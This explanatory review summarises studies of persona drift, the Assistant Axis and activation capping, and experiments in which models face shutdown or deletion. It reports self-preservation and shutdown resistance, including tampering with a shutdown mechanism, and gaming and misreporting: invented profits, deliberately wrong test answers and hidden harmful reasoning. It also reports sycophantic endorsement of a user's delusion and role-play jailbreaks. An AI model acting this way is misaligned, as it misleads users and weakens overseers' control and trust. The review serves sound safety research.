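The experiment used only one wording for each tone, and the impolite one also expressed impatience. GPT-3.5 wrote both after the team asked it for a polite version likely to succeed and an impolite version unlikely to, so the two may differ in more than politeness. The results show that a request's wording strongly affected some early models, but they don't establish that politeness was the reason.

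No published study seems to have repeated the tone comparison on current models. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested six newer chatbots on health topics but did not vary politeness. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each produced no disinformation in 90 attempts. Gemini 3.0 Pro refused all 30 direct requests but complied with all 30 that asked it to play a character. Grok 4 complied with 63% of direct requests and 33% of role-play requests.

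### A sad user with a false belief

Suppose a user writes, "I've felt low all week. Dad had a heart attack last year and I'm scared he'll have another. I think he should just cough hard until it stops." The Oxford Internet Institute's own summary (2026) of the warm-model study mentions the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warmer one might respond that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

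The table compares a good answer to this user with a good answer to someone who states the same belief without the sadness.

| Part of the answer | User states only the belief | User is also sad |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | None needed | "That sounds frightening, and I'm sorry it's been such a hard week." |
| Correction | Coughing won't stop a heart attack | The same |
| Advice | Call an ambulance immediately | The same |
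| Explanation | A blocked artery is starving the heart muscle of blood | Can be shorter, with an offer to say more |
| Closing | None needed | Asks how the user is coping, or offers to go through the warning signs |

The model can adapt the opening, length and closing to the user's mood, but it must keep the correction, the advice and its certainty about both the same. "Coughing may help some people" sounds gentler than "coughing won't stop it", but it is a different claim, and a family that believed it might delay calling for help. A reply that comforts the user and never mentions the coughing would be just as dangerous.

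Models can, to some extent, follow an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Shi and colleagues found that this instruction gave the best score of the eight prompts they tried, while an instruction to be warm throughout lowered GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%.

A test can also score factual claims and tone separately. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which studies models as data analysts, an LLM judge records whether pressure changed a factual claim or only the tone. Tone also needs checking. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreement with false claims from uncritical reinforcement of a user's emotions, such as affirming despair. A reply that corrected the myth about coughing but told the user they were right to expect the worst would be accurate about heart attacks and still sycophantic.

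## Simulated long conversations about feelings and machine consciousness

Most of the experiments so far put one emotional message before one request. People who confide in a chatbot or question it about its own existence often do so over many messages, and the model could change along the way without any single answer revealing it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models whose activations anyone can record. They measured how far each model's internal state moved from its trained assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. None of the models reasoned in writing before answering.

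### Mapping 275 characters

The team first recorded what happens inside a model when it plays someone else. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 characters, including an editor, a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per character, and the team collected another 1,200 from each model speaking as itself.

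An LLM judge sorted the in-character answers into those that fully adopted the role and those that still mentioned being an AI. The team then averaged the activations for each character, keeping full and partial role-play separate, which gave 377 to 463 points per model.

They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as a bard or a leviathan at one end and professional ones such as a reviewer or a consultant at the other. The characters fell in a similar order in every model, with correlations above 0.92. The model's default character was about 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

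Since the main direction seemed to measure how assistant-like a character is, the team defined an Assistant Axis directly:

*v* = (average activation when the model answers as itself) − (average activation over all fully played characters)

A model's position on the axis is the component of its activation *h* along *v*, which is *h* · *v* / |*v*|. This value is high when the model's state resembles its usual state as an assistant and low when it resembles role-play. Persona drift is a fall in this value during a conversation.

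### What a position on the axis means

A low position doesn't show which character the model is playing or whether that character is dangerous, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant. The map also leaves out most of what a model is processing. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish characters account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects things like topic and grammar.

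Steering gives some evidence that the axis affects behaviour. When the team told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the question.

The axis seems to come partly from the first stage of training, before a model learns to be an assistant. The team steered early versions of Gemma and a related Llama model towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. So in the therapy-like conversations, sounding like a therapist probably isn't enough to move a model away from the assistant end.

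### Four subjects and three simulated users

The conversations covered four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. For each subject, the team wrote five user profiles and had a model generate 20 topics per profile, which made 100 topics per subject. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user on every topic with each of the three tested models, which produced 3,600 conversations (100 topics × 4 subjects × 3 simulated users × 3 tested models). People then read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

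| Subject | One of the simulated users | Position of the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A student of physics and computer science with a problem set | Stayed near the assistant end |
| Writing | A magazine editor cutting repetitive phrases | Mostly stayed near it, with some drift in Gemma |
| Therapy-like talk | A graduate student who fears failure and writes late at night | Moved away |
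| Philosophy of AI | A media artist who speculates about AI | Moved away, and further than in any other subject for Llama |

The pattern held for all three tested models, whichever model played the user. It doesn't seem to depend only on whether the user is upset. In one coding topic, the student was anxious because a partner was counting on them, and in one writing topic, the editor's mind was racing as a deadline approached. But the simulated users had instructions to mention feelings only when this would get them better help, so the tested model may have seen little of that stress.

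Those instructions also make the result harder to apply to real users. The stated purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior in your conversation partner". A model given that aim may push harder for such behavior than a curious person would, especially in a conversation about consciousness, which offers more opportunities to do so than one about a software bug.

The philosophical conversations also combine existential framing with a speculative style. The media artist treats chatting as collaborative world-building and wants ideas to "grow in impossible directions", which invites imaginative writing. A matched control could discuss the nature of time in the same style, or ask the model about its consciousness in plain language. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the drift comes from the subject and how much from the style.

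Having a model play the user could add a further distortion. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) had pairs of models debate social and political questions for 20 turns. Each model first debated a copy of itself, which showed the style it settled into, and then debated different models. Partners shifted towards each other's styles, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

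Conversations between models can also drift without a human involved. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 finding by Anthropic that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. Similar feedback could cause some of the drift in the simulated philosophical conversations. Using three different models as the user makes it unlikely that one model's quirks explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't rule out this feedback, because all three were language models.

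### Which messages predicted drift

Lu and colleagues next looked at individual user messages, about 15,000 for each tested model. They turned each message into a numerical summary of its meaning and grouped similar messages. The table lists the types of message that came before the lowest and highest positions on the axis.

| Before low positions | Before high positions |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on itself ("You're still hedging") | Asking for a bounded task, such as a checklist |
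| Demanding an account of its experience ("tell me what the air tastes like") | Asking a technical question |
| Disclosing vulnerability, such as hands that shook in a pottery class | Asking how something is usually done |
| Asking for a particular voice in a piece of writing | Asking for edits to a draft |

Two of the low-position types involve existential framing. In one, the user rejects the model's cautious answer, and in the other, the user demands a sensory description that a language model could only invent. A student who calmly asks whether a model could be conscious does neither, and these results don't show that such a question causes drift.

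Drift isn't a safety failure in itself, as the harmless request for a particular voice shows. An editor who wants a rougher, more ironic paragraph is asking the model to stop sounding like an assistant, and a good answer will probably have a lower position.

### Slow erosion or the latest message?

The study's statistics suggest that long conversations don't gradually wear down a model's training, though people often imagine that they do. Anthropic's plain-language account of the study encourages the idea of gradual wear when it describes the models as steadily drifting away.

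Lu and colleagues tested how well the latest user message predicts the model's position in its next answer and the change in position from the previous answer. They measured this with R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. R² was between 0.53 and 0.77 for position, depending on the model, but only 0.10 for change.

An invented conversation shows why the difference matters. In the table, 0 is the normal assistant position, and more negative numbers are further from it. The third column shows where the model would be if each philosophical message pushed it one step further away and the effect lasted. The fourth shows where it would be if only the latest message had an effect.

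| Turn | User's message | Position if pushes add up | Position if only the latest message counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Philosophical | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | Philosophical | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | Philosophical | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | Philosophical | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | Coding | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | Philosophical | −5 | −4 |

If pushes add up, the type of message predicts the change in position perfectly (−1 for philosophy and 0 for coding) but predicts the position itself poorly, because the same type of message can come with a position of −1 or −5. If only the latest message counts, the type of message predicts the position perfectly but the change less well, because a philosophical message can bring a change of 0 or −4. The real results look much more like the fourth column.

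On average, therapy-like and philosophical conversations ended at a position well below that of coding conversations. This could happen without erosion if users' messages become more intense from turn to turn. A user who feels encouraged writes something bolder, the model answers in the same spirit, and the next message goes further. This loop could harm someone as much as erosion would, but changing the subject should largely reverse the shift.

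But the regression can't rule out erosion. A message reflects the conversation before it, so "You're still hedging" already shows that the user has been pressing for some time. Much of the high R² could also come from telling coding messages apart from philosophical ones. Between 23% and 47% of the variation in position remains unexplained, so the earlier conversation may matter too. A cleaner test would send the same final message after different conversations.

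*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of smaller models, suggests that the answer depends on the model. It found activation patterns in Gemma-3-4B that distinguish an immersed character from a detached assistant. One of these patterns is usually active when the model tells a story or plays a role, but it appeared in only 4.3% of the model's replies as an ordinary assistant. It appeared in 23% of replies when users expressed stress and 16.2% when they expressed anger. In these cases the model sometimes became theatrical or added stage directions.

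The team then ran longer conversations, in which Gemma entered this immersed state immediately and Llama-3.1-8B moved into it gradually over several turns. This is some evidence for gradual change in Llama, but both models are small and the researchers measured style rather than harm.

### Does drift lead to harmful answers?

Lu and colleagues tested this separately, using character prompts instead of the philosophical or therapy-like conversations. They gave each model one of the 275 character prompts and an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question in the next turn. With ten opening questions per character and 440 harmful questions, this produced 1.21 million answers per model (275 × 10 × 440).

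Models that were further from the assistant end after the first turn gave harmful answers more often in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful compliance. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, how often a model complied depended heavily on the character it was playing, and a demon complied more often than an angel.

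This is weak evidence about conversations on consciousness, because a prompt to play a demon, unlike a question about the model's inner life, tells the model to be wicked. Many of the harmful questions also address the model as though it already does the harmful thing, so a model in character may treat them as part of the role-play. A model that reaches the same position on the axis through a conversation about consciousness might pose much less risk. Researchers could test this by ending equally long conversations about philosophy and coding with the same standard harmful request and comparing how often the model complies.

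### Four conversations

The team also examined individual conversations in which a person or a model played a user who might draw out bad behaviour. These conversations show what can happen but not how often it does.

In one simulated conversation, a user talked to Qwen about AI consciousness. At first the model hedged and said it was not aware in the way a person is. The user kept insisting that something more was going on, and Qwen gave up that position. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, the model replied that the user was not losing touch with reality, and later called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Qwen was being sycophantic about a belief that was damaging the user's relationships. The existential framing and the user's persistence both seem to have contributed.

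Two other conversations involved users in distress. Qwen promised one user that it would always be there and supported their decision to stop talking to other people. Llama at first said it was there to assist the other user, but later claimed a special bond with them and failed to recognise a mental health emergency. The model's position fell gradually in both conversations, but the users' messages were also becoming more extreme.

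The fourth conversation began with a prompt that made Qwen play a criminal, and its position dropped at once. It then rose as the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests, but after its position returned to the normal range, it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. This fits the idea that the latest messages matter more than the accumulated effect of earlier ones.

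### Activation capping

If drift causes some of this behaviour, preventing it should help. Constant steering towards the assistant could make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which steps in only when the position falls too low. With *v* scaled to length 1 and *τ* as the lowest position allowed, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *τ* is 10. If the model's position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3*v* and brings the position back to 10. The rule changes the activation only along the axis. The team set *τ* near the average position of normal assistant answers and applied the rule at neighbouring layers (successive stages of a model's computation), using 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

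Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in a test of 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt telling the model to play a character likely to answer it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Anthropic's account gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

That reduction is relative. Without capping, the prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave rates of about 26% to 35%. The same questions without a character prompt drew harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, so capping removes much of the increase but far from all of it. The team also chose the layers and the value of *τ* based on results from these prompts, so the reduction might be slightly smaller on new ones.

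For conversations about feelings and consciousness, the evidence for capping comes from the case studies. The team replayed those conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. Qwen still discussed AI consciousness but no longer endorsed the user's beliefs, and both models suggested that the distressed users seek support from other people. This method makes the comparison fair, but the user's messages don't respond to the model's new answers. A real person might have calmed down after a more measured answer, or pushed harder.

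### Long coding sessions with frontier models

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement on one of the leading models of 2026. The measurement requires access to activations, which the developers of closed models don't share. The closest test measures behaviour instead, in real coding sessions rather than simulated conversations about feelings.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of programmers working with AI coding tools. They copied a session at various points and, in the copy, told the model to set the coding aside and asked it a short personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. The control was meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. This design is close to the cleaner test of erosion, because the final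 message stays fixed while the history changes.

An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. For example, a model scored high for denying that it had preferences and low for naming Python as its favourite. The table gives the average score after filler minus the average score after a real session, so a larger number means more drift.

| Model | Drift |
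|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 | 0.01 |

Newer models are not consistently more stable. Opus 5 drifted far more than Opus 4.8, while GPT-6 barely drifted at all.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over all sessions was 0.17 with the main judge, but other judges gave values as low as −0.12. The judges did agree that Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

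Across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. In one session examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after a single step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. History clearly matters, since the same question got different answers after filler than after real work. But thousands of further steps added little, which is hard to reconcile with drift building up slowly. Parts of unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the general kind of content seems to matter more than what happened in a particular session.

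Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions, even though it stayed near the assistant end when Lu and colleagues measured it answering coding questions. Both results can be right, because Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question, which gives a model more opportunity to depart from its usual manner.

Naming a favourite language is also very different from encouraging a delusion. When Ding and colleagues asked factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no drift. A short reminder returned nearly every model to its usual manner, but the reminder's wording, that the model had no aesthetic preferences, almost dictates the answer.

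### Objections to the axis

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse Qwen's drift by steering the model along the Assistant Axis. Its position moved back towards the assistant end, but its answers didn't become more assistant-like, and the judge's score fell by 0.24. The axis therefore doesn't capture everything people might mean by persona drift. They tested only one layer and a few steering strengths, and didn't check whether steering made the answers less fluent, so a different setup might work better.

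Another objection is that the axis comes from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the mapping in Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, with fewer characters and questions. It compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Its English axis closely replicated the original (0.964). The axes for other languages were less similar to the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili.

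In all 30 other languages, the model's normal assistant state was already below the lowest position that the English setting allows. Capping with that setting would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. A developer would probably have to set *τ* separately for each language.

Steering along the axis still worked outside English. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with a prompt that makes the model play an unscrupulous character. The harmful compliance rate was 51.1% without steering, 22.9% with steering towards the assistant end, and 57.7% with steering away from it.

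The Assistant Axis may also be one of many useful directions. Danilov and colleagues built a similar one but treat it only as a measuring scale, because they found many separate patterns behind the difference between assistant and character. Narrower directions might be better at detecting particular failures. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived directions for deception and sycophancy by prompting a model to play harmful and harmless characters. Across ten datasets, detectors built on these directions generalized better to new data than detectors trained on raw activations. Such a sycophancy detector could be more useful than the Assistant Axis in a conversation about consciousness, because the main danger there is that the model endorses a false belief, which it can do while still sounding like an assistant.

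## Experiments that threaten a model's existence or appeal to its moral status

Unlike a conversation about consciousness, a shutdown notice gives a model something to obey, so researchers can record what the model does as well as what it says. The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

### Palisade's shutdown task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a short series of easy maths problems on an isolated computer, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model made that request and allowed the shutdown, it could not finish the series. The team counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered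 with the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

In the simplest version, the prompt did not ask the model to accept a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of the claim that AI systems would be hard to switch off. That is not very surprising, since the models had been asked only to solve problems.

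A plain request in the user's message to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 was an exception. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with those in Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, a Futurism news article.

| Instruction about shutdown | Where it stood | Resistance, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93% |
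| Allow it | User's message | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | User's message | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | User's message | 2% |
| Allow it | System prompt | 97% |

The much-quoted 97% is therefore the rate for one model with the instruction in one place. Landymore quotes the strictest wording shortly before giving that figure, which could suggest that they belong together, but Grok 4 almost always complied when that wording was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers intend the system prompt to take priority, and nobody has explained why the opposite happened.

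Palisade also tested a threat to the model itself by adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown. In tests Palisade published in July 2025, the warning substantially increased resistance in every model that received it. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a modest rise in resistance among models that already resisted.

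This sentence adds existential framing, but it also changes the facts. Without it, a model could assume the shutdown affected only one machine and other copies would keep running. Palisade thinks the dramatic wording may lead models to infer the situation is fictional.

### Unclear instructions or a survival drive?

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, they rebuilt the task and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that triggered the shutdown. Even trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

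| What the prompt said | Compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down only after handing in the answers | 100% |

When Gemini did not comply, its reasoning was that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also often described the situation as possibly a puzzle. In 89% of the failures that occurred despite an advance warning, it included the idea that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

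The clarified wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with and without the threat of being wiped, in 500 runs. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later published a small replication using Palisade's code. In it, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction in the system prompt (Palisade had measured 23.4%) and in none with DeepMind's wording.

The threat of being wiped is the most direct test of existential framing in this dispute, and it had no effect. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.4%. But DeepMind added the threat only to the prompt that had already eliminated resistance, while Palisade added its sentence where some models were still resisting. A threat might affect behavior when instructions conflict but not when they are clear, in which case both results are right. DeepMind could have tested this by adding the threat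 to the prompt with 84% compliance.

Palisade's researchers replied that they largely agree about the cause. They had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and they too think the models resist mainly to finish the task. They disagree about how much the clearer wording proves. In their own tests, telling models that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model. They also argue that a determined researcher can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and that finding one does not explain why the behaviour occurred. Landymore reports that Palisade also said real instructions often conflict.

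Google DeepMind accepts that last point but calls it a risk of accidents, not evidence that a model has its own agenda. A commenter on the post objected to this distinction, arguing that safety researchers have long predicted that models would resist shutdown in order to finish a task, since staying on helps with almost any goal. One of the investigators replied that the source of the goal matters, because a sentence in the prompt can override a goal that came from the prompt but may not override one that the model carries from one context to the next.

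The dispute thus involves three explanations, and none of them covers everything.

| Finding | Unclear priorities | Strong pull to finish the task | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording removes resistance in three models | Explains it | Fits if the pull is weaker than a clear order | Fits poorly |
| Models accept shutdown once the task is done | Explains it | Explains it | Fits poorly |
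| Grok 4 resists in 67% of trials when told to stop even if unfinished | Explains it only partly | Explains it | Could explain it |
| "Never run again" raises resistance | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| The instruction works less well in the system prompt | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it |

A tendency to finish the task explains most of the results. Self-preservation is needed to explain only the "never run again" result, and a model that thinks it is in a story might also produce that result. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that the problem occurred mostly in one of the thirteen models.

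### Ordinary requests to stop

A model may also ignore a shutdown message because it doubts that the message is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on software, and let the model verify a digital signature before it decided. They tested seven recent models in 63,000 trials, using six requests that gave everyday reasons, such as a cancelled task or an exhausted budget.

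With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. Some of these failures were harmless. In almost a fifth of the failures in developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

Non-compliance was much higher in a smaller test without the signature check. On the harder set of tasks, it rose from 0% to 23.0% for Claude Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B. Doubt is only one possible reason, since in 77% of all failures in this test the model kept going without refusing or asking for a delay.

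Caution about unsigned messages can also be good behaviour. The team hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A test that counts only resistance to shutdown would still rank Gemini as the safer model.

The wording of the request mattered a great deal, although none of the six versions dwelt on the model ceasing to exist. Without the signature check, models ignored 31.1% of the budget warnings on the harder tasks but only 3.1% of the messages saying that a human overseer wanted an emergency halt. The budget warning seems to have made some models hurry to finish. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." An experiment on existential threats has to account for the effect of wording, because models ignored one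 of these requests ten times as often as the other even though neither contained such a threat.

### Deletion compared with restriction

SurvAIval (Zhang et al., November 2026) compared threats of different severity across 142 scenarios. In each one, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds faults in its own dose checks and has to report them, but the report will get it shut down.

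Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the conversations where agents showed self-preservation, the person never got what they needed. Agents resisted more often when they had to give up access or computing power (69% of conversations) than when they had to accept shutdown or make any other decision tested.

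For twelve of the scenarios, the team wrote eight variants that each weakened one source of pressure. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode had the largest effect, cutting the share of conversations in which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome from 24% to 12%. The share in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. So the threat of deletion produced a separate kind of resistance, on top of the task-related kind that Palisade and DeepMind discuss. The effect varied by model, from a 39-point improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5 to almost no change for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

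Like "never run again", the deletion threat gives the agent new information. Another variant came closer to changing only the wording. It exaggerated the plainly stated consequences into a disaster, and agents became slightly more obedient, with outcome-blocking self-preservation falling by 6 points. But this isn't a clean test of existential framing either, because a disaster can involve patients as well as the agent. No variant kept the facts fixed and added only a sentence about what deletion means for the model.

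Zhang and colleagues also had written reasoning from three models, which a separate LLM judge read without seeing what the agents did.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with saved reasoning | 230 | 231 | 54 |
| Reasoning calls the scenario a test | 5% | 95% | 98% |
| Reasoning mentions the agent's own survival | 50% | 97% | 74% |
| Self-preservation when it mentions survival and doesn't dismiss it | 59% | 71% | 73% |
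| Self-preservation when it mentions survival but dismisses it | 18% | 20% | 14% |

A mention of survival is not very informative by itself. Kimi K3 almost always mentioned it, but in most of its self-preservation cases the reasoning was mainly about the users who depended on it. Whether the model dismissed survival as a reason was much more informative, although this is a correlation, and reasoning can justify a choice as well as cause it. The experimental evidence is stronger for gpt-oss-120b, which mentioned its own survival in only 4% of conversations when the threat was a restriction, compared with 45% to 67% in the other conditions. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation cases, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35.

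Kimi and Qwen still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of the conversations where they suspected a test. In a separate check, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. The Qwen figures are the least reliable, because most of its 54 conversations come from one scenario.

Four pairs of scenarios show that a threat to an agent affects its behavior, but that a loss to other people can affect it more. On a short knowledge test, agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of conversations when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when a high score had no effect. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of conversations, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

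Earlier studies of deletion threats have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which a threat increased covert misbehaviour in Gemini 3 Pro under a particular system prompt, and another in which a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on rule-breaking.

### Threats without a control

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report more alarming numbers in *Survive at All Costs*. They put four models in charge of a company's accounts and told each one that consecutive losses would get it dismissed. All four reported the two profitable years correctly. By the third loss-making year, three invented a profit in four of five runs and the fourth did so in two of five. Every run included the threat, and the prompt also suggested that nobody might be checking, so the experiment can't show how much the threat contributed or whether the models would have hidden the losses without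 it.

The same team built a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas in which a model must choose between behaving ethically and preserving itself. Each model had to write one thought to show to users and a hidden "inner" thought. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of the thoughts for users and 92.7% of the hidden ones. That gap may reveal something about the model, but telling it to write a secret thought that differs from the public one also encourages it to role-play a schemer. Testing a version of each dilemma without the threat to the model would help distinguish these explanations.

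### Training a model to identify with something

A threat to delete "you" is ambiguous for a language model, because "you" could mean one running program, the file of parameters or the whole product line. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether what a model takes "you" to mean affects what it resists, using fine-tuning rather than prompting. For each of five meanings, they fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and when it ends, giving 25 trained versions. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim to be conscious.

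Each version then judged proposals that would end or replace one part of its deployment without affecting its work. The third column shows how much more often the trained versions rejected the proposal to end what they identified with. The last two columns show how often they agreed to be shut down and hand their work to a substitute.

| Trained to be | Proposal that ends it | Change in rejections | Accept an identical copy | Accept an unrelated model |
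|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | Delete every copy of the file | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | Stop it and start a new one | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | Retire the whole series | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | Replace the goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | Replace the preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

Before the extra training, the models accepted an identical copy 47% of the time and an unrelated model 58% of the time.

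The training did not make the models more resistant to every proposal. When a proposal would end something the models did not identify with, 14 of the 20 changes in their judgments were towards more acceptance. A model that identified with its parameters objected to deleting every copy of them, but usually accepted shutdown if the same parameters would run elsewhere. This could help explain why studies of deletion threats disagree, since shutting down a machine is a different threat from deleting the only copy of a model.

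Some effects went beyond shutdown. When Hao and Ho asked the models to configure a more capable successor, the original versions chose one that followed the human operator in 96% of answers. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose such a successor in 41% to 46% of answers, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often.

These results are choices between labelled options in hypothetical scenarios. The models had no tools, so they could not act on their choices, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The effect is still fairly convincing for stated choices because it appeared across five models. The result doesn't show that a user could produce the same effect by writing "you are your weights" in a message. Training changes the model for every later conversation, while a sentence in a prompt competes with what the model has already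 learned about itself.

### Models made to assert consciousness

Two research teams have trained models to talk as if they had an inner life. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text in which they claim to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises the results: the models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for autonomy and lasting memory, none of which the training text mentioned. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. All the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

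Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for human-like answers to 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" and compared each with a twin rewarded for machine-like answers. The human-like versions were less sycophantic on questions designed to induce sycophancy, but they answered less truthfully. Because the study compared the two versions with each other and not with the original model, either result could come from a change in the machine-like version. The main tests covered areas such as reasoning, truthfulness and sycophancy, not whether the models refuse harmful requests or comply with shutdown.

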